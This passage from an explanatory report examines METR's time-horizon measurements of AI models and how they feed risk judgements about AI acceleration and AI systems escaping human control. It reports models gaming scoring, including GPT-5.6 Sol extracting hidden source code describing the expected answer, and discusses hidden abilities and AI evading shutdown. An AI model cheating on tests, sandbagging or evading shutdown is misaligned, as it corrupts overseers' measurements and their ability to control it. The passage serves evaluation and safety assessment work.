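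Extrapolations from that figure depend heavily on the growth rate. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The horizon would reach a month in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, and a year later if it doubles every 196 days.

### From a horizon to a judgement of risk

In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR used the time horizon to assess whether OpenAI's models might make either of two dangers possible within six months. One was that AI would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was that AI systems would acquire the money and computers they need to run independently of people, and would evade attempts to shut them down.

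METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon on the same suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was in line with the trend. METR then checked whether it had underestimated the model. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR removed seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as successes the attempts in which the model had tricked the scoring. METR judged that neither change would affect its conclusion.

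METR then projected the horizon forward by resampling the data many times, each time estimating both Codex-Max's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also moved the starting point back, in case OpenAI had equally capable models before the release. Its upper estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. METR thought that most other ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours.

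A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half of the tasks longer than that, such as rebuilding an old video game by playing it. It would probably fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR argued that speeding up AI research tenfold would require automating nearly all of it, because checking and correcting AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. To operate independently, a system would have to work reliably while others tried to detect and stop it. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over those six months was very low, unless progress suddenly sped up.

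The last step depends on more than the horizon. METR assumed that models do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, so it treated the projection as a rough upper limit on their real ability. It had some evidence for this assumption, since earlier models that could solve hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and a trial in early 2025 had found little or no productivity gain from AI for experienced programmers. But models that usually do worse outside the test could still do better at some dangerous task the suite leaves out. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that training had given the model no incentive to hide its abilities.

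The projection held at least until 20 March 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Opus 4.6. That is close to the projected limit, which was meant to be a worst case. But the comparison is loose because Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model and METR tested it on the newer suite.

### Two models whose curves cross

A forecaster who compares only 50% horizons may misjudge which model is more reliable. On the original suite, METR gave Opus 4.5 a longer 50% horizon than Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes versus 2 hours 42 minutes) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes versus 32 minutes).

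The two horizons are enough to calculate each model's slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

For Opus 4.5, this is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or 0.585. For Codex-Max, it is ln 4 / ln(162/32), or 0.855. The curves cross at the task length t where

0.585 × (ln 289 − ln t) = 0.855 × (ln 162 − ln t).

The curves meet at a task length of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 75% of the time. The table shows the success rates the curves imply at other task lengths.

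| Time a person needs | Opus 4.5 | Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

Small differences in success rates on short tasks compound when a project requires many of them. If a project consisted of ten separate five-minute tasks that all had to succeed, Codex-Max would finish it about 61% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 41%. On a single eight-hour task, Opus 4.5 would be well ahead. Which model poses more risk would depend on the kind of project and on whether anyone corrects the model's mistakes.

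The crossing is uncertain. Using the 173 minutes that METR's January table lists for Codex-Max, instead of 162, moves it only slightly, to 49 minutes. But the range for Codex-Max's 80% horizon runs from 9 to 80 minutes. If the figure for Opus 4.5 is proportionally as uncertain, it could be between 8 and 72 minutes. If it were 40 minutes, the curves would cross at about 12 minutes, and if it were 57, they would have the same slope and never cross. Both models attempted the same tasks, so some of the errors cancel in a comparison, but the published ranges don't show how many.

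METR also had too few tasks to estimate slopes well. In the March analysis, it left out one group of tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on that group from the rest. The predictions were best when all models shared a single slope, which prevents their curves from crossing. The estimated differences in slope were too noisy to improve the predictions, though the models' true slopes may still differ.

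A few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the record had only improved. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), explains that a curve with only two adjustable values can't fit short and long tasks separately, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

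A newer benchmark, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence that models can change places in this way. It gave models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and retested six of the models under shorter limits. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but at the full limit Fable 5.2 led by 54.6% to 44.2%, with an uncertainty range of 3.7 to 17.1 points for its lead in a task-by-task comparison. These limits apply to the model's working time, not the time a person would need, so the result is only a parallel to the crossing horizons, but it still shows that a ranking at one limit may not hold at another.

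### Tasks of the same length

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public list of its measurements, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

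Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Its average success rate would then be 50%, but a second attempt at each task would raise the share with at least one success to only 58%. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise that share to 75%. A forecaster cannot determine from the horizon alone which of these figures to use.

Two models can also reach 50% by completing different tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models completed overlapped largely but not fully, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Strength on particular tasks can lengthen a model's horizon. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, the same change altered the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

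Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks in which the model has to optimise a program or a small language model. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation work. If the improvement comes from a general skill at optimisation, 12 hours is a fair average for this suite but too high for most tasks that involve no optimisation.

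A task's length also doesn't measure how messy it is. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Messiness therefore seems to lower the time horizon more than it slows its growth.

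Time horizons also depend on whose working time is measured. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon in contractor time would be about 7 to 24 minutes of work for those maintainers. METR therefore compares its horizons with the work of a new employee or freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

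### Horizons in other fields

The main suite combines software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity in one figure, so it gives no separate horizon for cyberattacks. It is even less informative about fields outside computing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes would have a computer-use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

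These figures date from early 2025 and are rough. METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks, so it had to assume a typical slope, and some benchmarks had no human completion times. Clumsy mouse control is one explanation for the gap. Inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures on one of the two computer-use benchmarks, but models also did poorly on the other, where they could read a page's structure as text.

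Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software but were roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Physical work can lag further behind, and METR's note on limitations puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. A forecaster who applied a software horizon to a project with web or laboratory steps would need to know whether people would do those steps.

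A time horizon makes little sense in some fields, because the method depends on longer tasks being harder. Questions about long videos, for example, are not much harder than questions about short ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those between 30 and 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but that would not mean the model could do 1,000 minutes of work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no clear relationship with the price of the job, and METR doesn't know why, since a higher price ought to indicate more work.

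### Where the measurement runs out

The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can barely measure the strongest models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public list, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By mid-August, METR had added no newer model.

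The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them, so METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. Its March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated, which lengthens the measured horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this shortened those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

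In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's cheating attempts (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
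| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None published |

The same choice had changed Codex-Max's horizon by less than half. The usual rule can underestimate a model's ability, because it gives no credit when a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. The 11.3 hours therefore reflect both the model's skill and its tendency to cheat. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

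METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had used the horizon to support its judgement of risk in the Codex-Max report, but here it used other evidence to decide how much to trust the horizon. OpenAI had to approve both reports before publication, although METR says the review of the second did not change its conclusions.

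The test setup can matter as much as the scoring. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a different suite without letting it write out its reasoning. The 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes under the same restriction, on mathematics alone. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Astra completed nearly all of the tasks, so its result is rough, but it suggests that even a trend several years long can fail within months.

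### Comparison with a composite index

A time horizon may add little information to a model's overall score. In its study of other fields, METR recalculated the horizons on its own suite from each model's overall percentage, assuming the same slope for every model. The results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. With a shared slope and a fixed set of tasks, each percentage corresponds to exactly one horizon, so the conversion adds no information about the model.

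The link with the Epoch Capabilities Index is also close, and Ho and colleagues published a formula for converting their capability estimates into horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is capability on their original scale. The table compares the formula's results with METR's measurements on the original suite.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Measured horizon |
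|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula reproduces the growth from minutes to hours and is never wrong by much more than a factor of two. Both recent Claude models have longer horizons than it predicts, which fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are better at software engineering than their general index scores suggest. A horizon may therefore reveal some specialisation in software. But METR's uncertainty ranges cover about a factor of two in each direction, and the index scores and horizons may come from different model settings, so six models are too few to separate specialisation from error.

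Neither measure distinguishes well between models of similar age. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in the horizon, about as large as the usual error in a single measurement. The slope could in principle distinguish models that the index rates as equal, as it does for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max, but METR would need many more tasks to estimate it reliably. METR says in its note on limitations that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, which is more than Time Horizon 1.1 contains in total.
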